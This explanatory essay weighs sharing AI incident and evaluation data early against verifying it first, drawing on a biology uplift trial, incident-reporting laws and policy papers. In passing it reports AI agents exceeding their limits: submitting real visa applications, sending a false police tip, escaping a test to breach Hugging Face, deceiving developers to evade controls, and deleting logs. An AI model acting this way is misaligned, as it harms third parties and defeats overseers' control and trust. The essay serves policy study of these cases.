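# Sharing unverified AI incident and evaluation data before release and regulatory decisions

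## Why evidence about AI often arrives after the decision

Unverified AI data consists of reports of what AI systems did, and results from tests of them, that nobody independent of the source has checked or reproduced. AI companies, outside testers and government agencies produce a lot of it. Checking a finding can take weeks or months, but the decision that depends on it, such as whether to release a model, restrict it or write a rule about it, may be due in days. People disagree about whether to share the data at once, verify it first, or report it in stages, beginning with a small audience.

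A 2025 laboratory trial illustrates the problem. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do very well on written biology tests, in some cases better than experts. This raised a worry that they could coach a beginner through the lab work needed to make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked without human guidance from 26 June to 22 August 2025 on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group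 had submitted them.

The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed them, a difference that was not significant.

The trial had too few successes to show that LLMs don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the lower rates they got, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis added after the fact, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLM access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest hindrance or a better than twofold boost. People with LLMs also got further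 through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The fairest reading is probably that LLMs gave some help, of unknown size but likely not enormous.

The paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. Two of the models became available to participants during the trial, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so participants had Claude Opus 4.1 for one week out of eight.

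Six months is quick for a trial of this size, but the leading AI model can change several times in that period. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores models on an index built from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). By its count, GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, while seventeen models led between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. At least four new models took the lead between the trial's last session and the date on the paper: GPT-5 Pro in October, Gemini 3 Pro in November, GPT-5.2 Pro in December and GPT-5.3 Codex in February.

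That count exaggerates the pace a bit, because Epoch treats any rise in the score as a change of leader, and some of the gaps fall within the margin of error. A new leader on a general index also may not be any better at guiding someone through cell culture. In Hong and colleagues' study, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which suggests that hands-on skill is hard to learn from text. That will probably remain true after the models of 2025 are replaced. The success rates may not hold for newer models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case at the frontier.

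Evaluation methods also arrive late. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, gives guidance on measuring "uplift", or how much AI help increases what a person can do. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) On 24 November 2026, fifteen months after the trial ended, the guidance was still a first draft, open for comment until 22 February.

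### What counts as an incident, and who hears about it

The biology trial is an example of an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Evaluators choose the question in advance, whereas AI incidents are unplanned. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or took a significant action that nobody had authorised. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not.

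Official definitions of an AI incident vary, so the same event could count under one and not another. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that NIST and two US security agencies published in October 2026. The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself, such as browsing or running code) does something significant that nobody instructed and so exceeds the limits its operator had set. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. In Hoefer's example, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it submitted visa applications on the real State Department site. If an outsider had tricked the model into doing this, it would not primarily be a control incident under the guidance.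 NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report with a wider scope, which includes attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

Notification means telling an authority or an affected party about an incident, usually in confidence, while publication means making the finding available to everyone. People arguing about "disclosure" often misunderstand each other because they don't distinguish the two. Someone who opposes early publication may have no objection to early notification.

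### How a finding becomes firmer

Verifying a finding means reproducing it, examining the logs and comparing it with what other models do. This usually happens in steps, and the finding can stall at any of them.

Evidence about AI starts with a single observation, such as an odd transcript, a surprising score, or a user complaint. At this point, a bug in the test is often as plausible an explanation as the model's behavior. The team that made the observation then tries to reproduce it.

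Reproducing a reported behaviour is hard because LLMs have randomness built in. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at NIST's workshop raised this problem for incidents: AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may struggle to recreate what happened. A few failed attempts to reproduce a rare behaviour are therefore weak evidence that it isn't there. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, and the runs are independent, ten repeats will all come up clean with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once.

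When an outsider makes the finding, the affected developer then checks it. The developer usually knows what nobody else does, such as which version of the model was running, what hidden instructions it had and which filters were on, so it can spot an error in the outsider's setup in an afternoon. But it also has an interest in finding an error, so its check can't be the final one.

Next, a team with no stake in the result tries to reproduce it with its own setup, ideally on several models, because the right response depends on whether every model shows the behaviour or only one does.

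Peer review, if it happens at all, tends to come at the end. Reviewers look for flaws in the paper's reasoning but rarely rerun the experiment. A result may therefore have had peer review without independent reproduction, or the reverse.

Hong and colleagues registered their plan before participants began, had an independent statistician do the randomising, and kept the analysts blind to who was in which group. These precautions make it much harder for researchers to fool themselves, but their trial is still only one, run at one site, and a second team might get a different answer with different novices.

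Incidents need a somewhat different approach because investigators can't rerun the events of last July and have to work from records. According to Hoefer, the October guidance asks developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-evident logs and reconstruct what their agents did. Without such logs, waiting longer may never produce evidence beyond the first observation.

### Where the time goes

"Delay" can refer to four different waits: from the event to its detection, from detection to notification, from notification to publication, and from publication to a verified finding. These waits have different causes, and a remedy for one may not shorten the others.

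Detection can easily be the longest part of the delay. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. By Hoefer's account, Anthropic detected it in late September and the department heard in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. Better monitoring might have saved weeks, whereas a strict deadline for companies to report what they find would have saved days. Participants at the NIST workshop also thought monitoring was generally weak, because the usual tools for watching networks and user accounts can miss an agent's unauthorised actions.

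Once a company knows of an event, it has to decide whether it counts as an incident, whom to tell and how much to tell them. Hoefer points out that a candid report, which sets out what failed and when the company found out, is also useful evidence for a plaintiff or prosecutor. The more useful a report is for safety, the more a company's lawyers may want to withhold it. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, and within days it put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process.

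The wait between notification and publication can last indefinitely. An authority may have good reason to keep a report confidential, such as a flaw that has not been fixed, and a company may simply prefer not to publish. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft, which never published a report on Bing Chat, its chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. The paper calls this selective disclosure. It makes the public record skewed as well as late.

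Verifying a result after publication adds further delay, and the biology trial could be hard to verify. A faithful repeat would need the models of mid-2025, and developers retire old models. A repeat with current models would answer a more useful question, but if the result differed, it would be hard to tell whether the first result was wrong or the models had improved.

The order isn't fixed, either. Checking a finding before publication makes the third wait longer and the fourth shorter. The total may hardly change, but fewer people know about the finding while it is being checked. Sharing early can shorten the second and third waits, and perhaps the fourth if more people start checking sooner, but it can't help when no one has noticed the event.

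### The evidence dilemma, and who faces it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) aims to help policymakers deal with what is known as the "evidence dilemma". It describes AI systems as gaining capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes in slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts on weak evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to a harm it could have prevented. The report is the second edition of a survey of the science that grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, and the first edition already used the term in 2025. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel.

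Waiting does not always produce strong evidence, though the dilemma assumes it does. In 2025, several major developers released models with heightened safeguards after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing on the survey. If they had waited for the biology trial that came out in February 2026, they would have learned that a very large effect on typical lab tasks was unlikely. But the trial's interval still ranged from slight hindrance to a 2.6-fold boost, and it covered older models than the ones they were by then preparing to ship.

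Those were developers' decisions. A developer chooses whether to release a model, when, and with which safeguards, and it normally sees the test results before anyone else. Authorities decide on restrictions and rules. In the EU, the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. In the United States, much of the existing framework is voluntary, like the October guidance. An authority typically learns of a problem later than the developer and knows less about it. Because its decision can bind the whole industry, it has reason to want firmer evidence, which is harder for it to get than for the developer.

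Developers and authorities decide separately whether to share a finding and whether to act on it by changing what a developer or its customers may do. An authority can receive an unverified report, ask for the logs and pay for a second test while leaving the model on the market. A developer can hold back a release because of a result that it never discloses. The survey by Bengio and his co-authors is an example of sharing without acting, since it gives decision-makers evidence but, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* points out, makes no specific policy recommendations.

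The mistakes also do different amounts of harm. A false alarm (a report of danger that verification does not confirm) takes up some hours if it reaches a few officials in confidence, but if it takes a product offline, every customer loses access. Publication is only sharing, yet nobody can take it back, while a government can lift a restriction the following week. When a government suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of an unverified report, critics could object to the suspension and still think it was right to share the report.

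## The case for sharing data before it is verified

People who favour early sharing mostly want developers to be required to tell someone outside the company about a possible problem before anyone has proved it is real. Hardly anyone wants companies to publish every odd transcript on the day they find it. The main argument for early sharing is that outsiders can't check a finding they have never heard of. If a finding must be proved before it is shared, often the only people who can prove it are those with the most to lose from doing so.

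### How a demand for proof leads to delay

Casper and colleagues, whose paper also describes the Bing Chat case, give the fullest version of the argument. They start from a circular problem. Opponents of a new rule say there is too little evidence of harm to justify it, but private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release, as Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) points out. If that objection blocks a rule that would make companies release some of this information, the evidence remains private. Casper and colleagues conclude that "our first regulatory goal must be producing evidence".

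Companies in other industries have held off regulation for years by playing up scientific uncertainty, as in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign before he broke with the company: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

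The danger was real in all four historical disputes, so they can't show how often a request for more evidence is sensible. By the mid-1960s, the tobacco companies were also disputing strong evidence that many scientists had already checked, which is different from asking for a first check on a finding that nobody has reproduced. The examples do support the claim that a company that gains from delay will ask for more evidence however much there is.

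Casper and colleagues also argue that the people who produce the evidence skew it, often unintentionally. Researchers favour questions they can measure. It is fairly easy to train a model not to say hateful things about a group, but subtler prejudices remain in the associations it makes and are harder to test for. Research also tends to miss harms that have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions helped engineers discount safety warnings before the launch that destroyed it. And much of the research comes from the companies that regulation would affect. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all ranked among the top 20 organisations by number of papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference.

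Verification can't correct this kind of skew, because even a perfect reproduction covers only what the first team found convenient to study. Early sharing would correct only part of the skew, since many of the first reports would come from the same companies.

Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

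Casper and colleagues propose 15 process rules. Among other things, developers would register their most advanced models with a government, commission outside risk assessments, monitor models after release and report substantial incidents "in a timely manner". Authorities would see the full documents, and the public would see redacted versions. When they compared the EU and six countries in February 2025, only Brazil and the EU required incident reports. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring them.

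Requiring documentation is especially important in this scheme because companies have a reason not to write things down. Lawyers commonly warn engineers that an email about a possible defect may end up in front of a jury. A duty to document takes away the option of keeping no record. Developers might object that the documents will lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, and that evidence is meant to inform their decisions.

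That reply works for accurate information but barely addresses reports that turn out to be wrong. In that argument, the harm from an unnecessary process rule is some extra paperwork. A mistaken incident report can do much more harm than that if a government acts on it.

### Reporting before anyone is sure

The state laws make the duty to report depend on facts that nobody has established yet. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, examine the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is identical in all three states. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

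When OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outsiders couldn't tell whether the event qualified as a reportable incident. That depended partly on whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Under a definition like this, a company may need to finish its investigation before it knows whether it has to report the event. Arnold and Llerena think this order is backwards: "The purpose of incident reporting is to produce that information".

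Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much the information is likely to change what the government or the public believes about a risk. The duty would cover unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures, including those in models that a company has not released. They also want agencies to pass reports on to people who can verify them. Some state laws restrict this, so a report may stay with a state agency that has neither the staff nor the authority to do much with it. They suggest sharing reports with the federal government and close allies, and telling the public where appropriate.

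*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI, makes a similar case based on how recent incidents became public. People learned of them through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, the companies they had breached, and government evaluators. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but the EU's rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

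GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) goes further and defines incidents to include near misses. Under the October guidance from NIST and the two security agencies, sharing near misses is voluntary for US companies. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the Super Intelligence Force is considering mandatory reporting.

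GovAI also proposes piloting "safe harbor" arrangements to get candid reports early. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier think-tank proposal, describes these as provisions that protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. That would ease Hoefer's legal worry about candid reports. But people harmed by a failure could find it harder to get compensation, which may be why GovAI proposes only a pilot. The US government may be moving the same way. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's news item, says the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report critical incidents.

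There is some evidence that early reports help others find problems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that after the Hugging Face breach became known, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. Presumably they learned from the news what to look for in their own records. Hugging Face disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible, so the first report was incomplete on an important point.

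### How weak reports add up

Several weak reports can also together reveal something that no single report would. Suppose a company sees one of its agents delete its own logs during a test. The company had put the chance that agents really do this at 5%, and faulty test software could easily produce the same result. If the observation is three times as likely when the behaviour is real as when it isn't, the odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19. That is a probability of about 14%, which is probably too low to make anyone call a regulator.

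Now suppose that four companies have each seen this once, using unrelated test software. Each report triples the odds, so the four together raise them from 1:19 to 81:19, a probability of 81%. If each company withholds its report until it has verified it, each may put the probability at only 14% and reasonably drop the matter. Someone with all four reports has a good reason to investigate. Fully verifying the report at one company wouldn't show whether the fault lay in that company's model or in how the whole industry trains agents.

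The calculation only works if the reports are independent. If the four companies all use the same faulty software, four reports provide about as much evidence as one. The calculation also leaves out any company that looked for the behaviour and didn't find it, so a collection containing only reports of the behaviour will exaggerate the danger. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes a related difficulty. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, but people may also be using them twice as much or reporting more of what goes wrong. Distinguishing these explanations requires a figure for how many times harm could have occurred, as well as a count of harms.

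Some harms are visible only when someone combines the reports. In Germany's fuel market, pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any explicit coordination, but no individual price change would have looked like an incident. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) uses this case to criticise draft EU reporting guidelines for assuming that one system causes each incident in a single occurrence.

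Public-health agencies have long worked with incomplete reports. They correct case counts for delays, changes in testing and media attention, then judge what phase an outbreak has reached. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries the same approach on 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on media reports. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake tools, the paper finds a lasting rise that began in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The analysis used data up to September 2025, so it doesn't show that anyone could have spotted the rise at the time.

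Self-driving cars offered a better test, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions. Abraham and colleagues compared those mandatory reports with the database's count of incidents and found a correlation of only 0.12. When the team used each series separately to estimate which phase the risk had reached, the results agreed in 15% of months, against about 10% expected by chance. Collecting more reports may therefore not help much if journalists' interest determines which events enter the database. This weakens the case for pooling whatever reports surface and strengthens LawAI's case for a duty to report.

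### False alarms and worn-out attention

Early sharing works only if recipients treat the reports as provisional, and they may not. Abraham and colleagues give an example from 2026, when the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post stating that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed its claim about deepfake fraud to a "study". This is only one case, and the post didn't qualify its claim, so the example doesn't show that readers ignore explicit warnings. But it suggests that people who cite an incident report may soon drop the word "preliminary".

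Recipients can also stop paying attention. Suppose a narrow reporting rule brings a regulator 20 reports a year, of which 10 concern real problems. A broader rule brings 500, of which 18 are real. The regulator has the staff to examine 100 reports properly and can't tell in advance which ones are real. It finds all 10 real problems under the narrow rule but only three or four, on average, under the broad one, where about 96 of the 100 reports it examines don't concern real problems. Its staff will probably start to skim. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how AI regulators respond to repeated false alarms.

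The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, would keep near misses and false positives out of formal reporting for a related reason. It argued in May 2026 that voluntary channels suit these cases better, and that very broad mandatory reporting triggers could discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. Its members aren't neutral, because they would have to comply with those triggers. Arnold takes the opposite view, saying in LawAI's write-up of a panel discussion that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient".

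Confidence labels are the simplest answer to both problems but, on their own, probably the weakest. Abraham and colleagues describe a better version, in which a panel of experts declares what phase a type of incident has reached, and each phase comes with suggested responses, such as early-warning monitoring or audits. This gives officials more guidance than the label "preliminary". However, convening a panel takes time, and the case studies don't test whether officials would respond proportionately.

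Corrections help when the same people receive both versions. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill that Congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026. The bill would have developers send the Department of Commerce an initial report and then supplements as they learn more, so the department would know which report to revise. But newspaper readers who saw the first story may never see the correction. Corrections also can't recover the time anyone has already spent on a false alarm.

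Limiting the audience is a good way to reduce overreaction, since a confidential report to a few officials is unlikely to become a headline. But it also means fewer people can check the report. Arnold and Llerena themselves credit outside experts, who discussed the Hugging Face breach in public, with many of the most useful questions about it. Limiting the audience also doesn't reduce fatigue, because the same few officials receive all the reports.

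The most promising reply to the problem of fatigue is to sort and combine reports. Hoefer points out that a large set of reports would show which events look alarming in tests but rarely progress towards harm, so regulators could learn what to set aside. Regulators would first need to receive many reports, including many false alarms. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies submit many reports in periodic batches, with fast reporting only for the most severe incidents. A periodic summary could include the number of clean test runs, which would also help with Santoro's denominator problem. But it is of little use for a release decision due within days, when an official may have only one unverified report.

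## The case for verifying first

People who say "verify first" may mean that a company should check a finding before telling anyone outside, before publishing it, or before anyone acts on it, for instance by suspending a model. The best-known writers who favor caution mainly want checks before action. Hardly any of them ask companies to keep unverified reports from the authorities, so they disagree less with advocates of early reporting than the slogan suggests.

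### A high standard for costly decisions

In September 2024 Californians were debating SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that month. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard makes the evidence harder to gather, and point out that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties that the paper did not disclose.

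Bommasani and colleagues don't define "highly committal". Presumably it covers a ban on releasing a type of model but not a confidential report to a regulator. They want early-warning mechanisms "as soon as possible", and these would give little early warning if they accepted only verified findings. The mechanisms would draw on both laboratory tests and reports of real-world misuse. Bommasani and colleagues also want someone to work out who should receive the warnings.

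They also propose a "blueprint" that matches possible conditions, such as a model having a certain capability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a condition will ever arise may still agree on what to do if it does. Officials could then have the slow political argument in advance and only need to check the facts when a report came in.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a narrower argument about estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put that chance at 3% by 2100, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with a strong record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38%. The two groups remained that far apart after months of trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no past event is similar enough, and no theory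 good enough, to settle the matter.

A forecaster's track record can't show whether their estimates of very rare risks are accurate either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But the two differ on only about 1% of events, and their scores on those differ only slightly, so the first forecaster's average advantage is around one part in 10,000. Each would have to make something like a hundred million forecasts before that advantage could be distinguished from chance.

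An incident report is different because someone can check it. If a tester reports that a model wrote working malware, another team can try to reproduce the result the next day. Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument does apply to incident reports. They say a government must be able to justify a burdensome restriction to the people it affects, and an official who suspends a product because of an unchecked report can give its users little explanation.

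A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty weakens arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but he also recommends other ways to handle uncertainty.

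Bommasani and colleagues apply their high standard to policy, but developers also make decisions that are hard to reverse. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore want a lower threshold for treating a capability as dangerous when the weights will be public. If irreversible decisions need better evidence, a developer should have good evidence of safety before such a release. By the same reasoning, a regulator could reasonably ask for a short delay on weaker evidence of danger, because a short delay is easy to reverse.

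### The comparison that early reports lack

Cautious writers often want evidence of marginal risk, the risk that an AI system adds to what people can already do with existing tools. A chatbot that explains how to grow a virus adds little risk if a textbook explains it equally well.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for assessing the risk that an open model adds. The analyst identifies the threat and who might carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without the model and the existing defences. Only then does the analyst estimate how much risk the model adds. Finally, the analyst asks how easily defenders could adapt and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

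When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of possible misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that this doesn't make the studies wrong. One of the seven examined biological risks. Open models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information is on the internet, so the models' accuracy alone doesn't show that they add danger.

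In the 2025 biology trial, the group with AI help had four successes and the group without it had five. The four successes would have sounded alarming without that comparison.

Trials that compare people with and without AI are slow because they need many participants. Suppose the true success rate is 5% without AI and 10% with it. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, nearly six times as many people in total as the biology trial had. Comparisons between models can be much faster, since a tester can put the same prompts to several models in an afternoon. Such a test might show that a reported flaw is common across the industry, but it can't measure how much any model helps a criminal.

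Early reports usually include neither comparison, because a tester who sees a dangerous answer has a transcript from one model and has had no reason to recruit a control group. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most formal evaluations also still fail to measure models systematically against existing tools and other models. A regulator who insisted on evidence of marginal risk would therefore have to set aside most formal evaluations along with the early reports.

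Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. He defines marginal risk as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy, which makes his test much harder to pass than Kapoor and colleagues' test. If AI made email fraud ten times as common, Kapoor and colleagues would count the increase as marginal risk, but Casado might not, because email fraud is an old type of crime.

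Casado's main example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that many people called too dangerous to release. He wrote that far more powerful models had since been in use for years "with minimal effects on the threat landscape". The warnings about GPT-2 do look like a false alarm, but one false alarm doesn't show how often such warnings are wrong. He also wrote this in December 2024, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2024) quotes him acknowledging that he has a bias as a venture capitalist and should not drive the conversation.

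Casado cites "a highly respected collection of organized experts" in support. Seven of these experts, including Narayanan, signed both Kapoor and colleagues' paper and the 2024 paper by Bommasani and colleagues, so the agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and can't cover risks that nobody has thought of. Tse and colleagues add that small increases in risk can accumulate. If each of ten successive models raised a risk by 7% (an invented figure), the risk would nearly double, even though each model looked acceptable next to the one before. Comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date would reveal the trend.

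### Why a first report is hard to take back

One common reason for caution is that people go on believing a first report after someone corrects it, and psychologists have good laboratory evidence for this. In the standard experiment, volunteers read 10 to 15 statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. Early on they read that carelessly stored flammable liquids were to blame, and later they read a retraction. When they then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions, they still tend to rely on the withdrawn claim.

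According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, a correction usually makes people rely less on a false claim, but they often still rely on it more than people who never read the claim. This can happen even when people remember the correction or are warned in advance, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*.

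Alarming claims may retain more influence after correction than reassuring ones. In the study *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections eliminated the persuasive effect of positive misinformation but not that of negative misinformation. The corrections worked about equally well on both, but the negative claims had a larger effect to begin with. A false alarm about a model is also negative, so its influence might well persist after a correction.

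These experiments didn't involve regulators reading AI test results, so applying them to regulators is an inference. Evidence from medicine suggests that experts also keep using withdrawn findings. The Conversation reports that researchers in Japan found 127 reviews and clinical guidelines that cited retracted trials without caution and had not been corrected. A study for the Peer Review Congress, a conference on research publishing, identified 398 cases in which a guideline cited a paper after its retraction. Some of the writers probably didn't know about the retractions, which is a different problem from believing a claim despite knowing it was withdrawn. Journals had presumably also had many of the retracted papers reviewed before publishing them. Checking before publication should reduce the number of errors, but those that get through may persist just as long and carry more authority.

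Numbers may have an especially lasting influence. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the tournament's published medians will anchor later forecasts, so that estimates converge without new evidence. They raise this only as a possibility and have not measured it. If they are right, a tester with a shaky result might do better to send a regulator the transcripts without the headline percentage.

Another reason for caution is that a developer can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. If it receives only a summary, it can't spot a mistake in the tester's setup or fix a real flaw. This is a reasonable objection to acting on secret evidence, but the remedy is to share more of the evidence, and sooner, at least with the developer. The main exception is a report that the developer has been hiding something, since early notice might give it time to alter or remove records.

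Rivals may also benefit from an alarming report. A competing AI company gains customers if a regulator suspends the leading model, and it is one of the few organisations with the skill to find a flaw in that model. Casado raises a related worry about regulatory capture, in which companies turn regulation to their own advantage. A motive doesn't make a report false, but an independent rerun of the test before a government acts would guard against bias on either side. The first report should also say who paid for the test.

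### Who wants what checked, and when

Narayanan and Kapoor state their version of "verify first" most clearly. They want forecasters to explain their methods, but say outright that they are not asking them to stop publishing. They hold policymakers responsible for any misuse of the numbers. Bommasani and colleagues also want high standards before action, and they leave what to share with the public, trusted third parties and the government for further study.

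Casado comes closest to objecting to publication. In the *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, he complained that alarming claims with little or no data distort public perception and lead to misguided regulation. But he meant predictions of human extinction, whereas a company's report of what its agent did contains at least some data. Anthropic's objection to the June 2026 directive on Claude Fable 5 concerned an action rather than publication.

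Few openly argue that data must be verified before it is shared. The Frontier Model Forum comes closest. It wants to keep near misses and false positives out of formal reporting, but would let companies share them voluntarily. A company can also verify first without defending the practice, by continuing to investigate before it shares.

### From demanding evidence to producing it

In July 2025, all seventeen people who wrote the 2024 paper, with three others, published a successor in *Science*. Stanford HAI introduced it as an account of how policymakers can "grow the evidence base now". The group did not repeat the demand for a high evidentiary standard. They asked policymakers to encourage testing before release, require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harm after release. They also noted media reports that companies under pressure to release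 models were giving their own testers less time.

This brought them much closer to Casper and colleagues. They acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries had exploited scientific uncertainty, and they wanted companies to disclose information to the public in many cases, not only to governments. The two groups now agree on much of what would produce evidence, but they still differ in emphasis on how long a government should wait for it before restricting developers.

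Casado's firm, a16z, has stayed closer to the stricter view. In *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, the firm says governments should enforce existing laws first, and that any new laws should be evidence-based and clearly define marginal risks.

### When the developer controls the access

Requiring verification can in effect give the accused company a veto, because the developer often controls the access needed to check a claim. Outsiders can use many leading models only through the developer's own service. Many developers also forbid jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A researcher who tries to reproduce a safety failure may therefore lose their account or face legal action. The *Science* paper calls for legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules and disclose their findings responsibly. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates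 had called for similar protection in an open letter.

Even with an account, an outsider can only send a model prompts and read its answers. Tse and colleagues explain that this kind of testing gives only a lower bound on the model's worst behaviour. An outsider can confirm a danger by reproducing it, but failing to reproduce it doesn't rule it out. Ruling it out requires access to the model's weights and internal states.

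Publishing the weights solves the access problem, but by then it is too late to stop the release. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that produced the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, got around this with its GLM-5.3 model because it was willing to have the model tested first. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, and Z.AI released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

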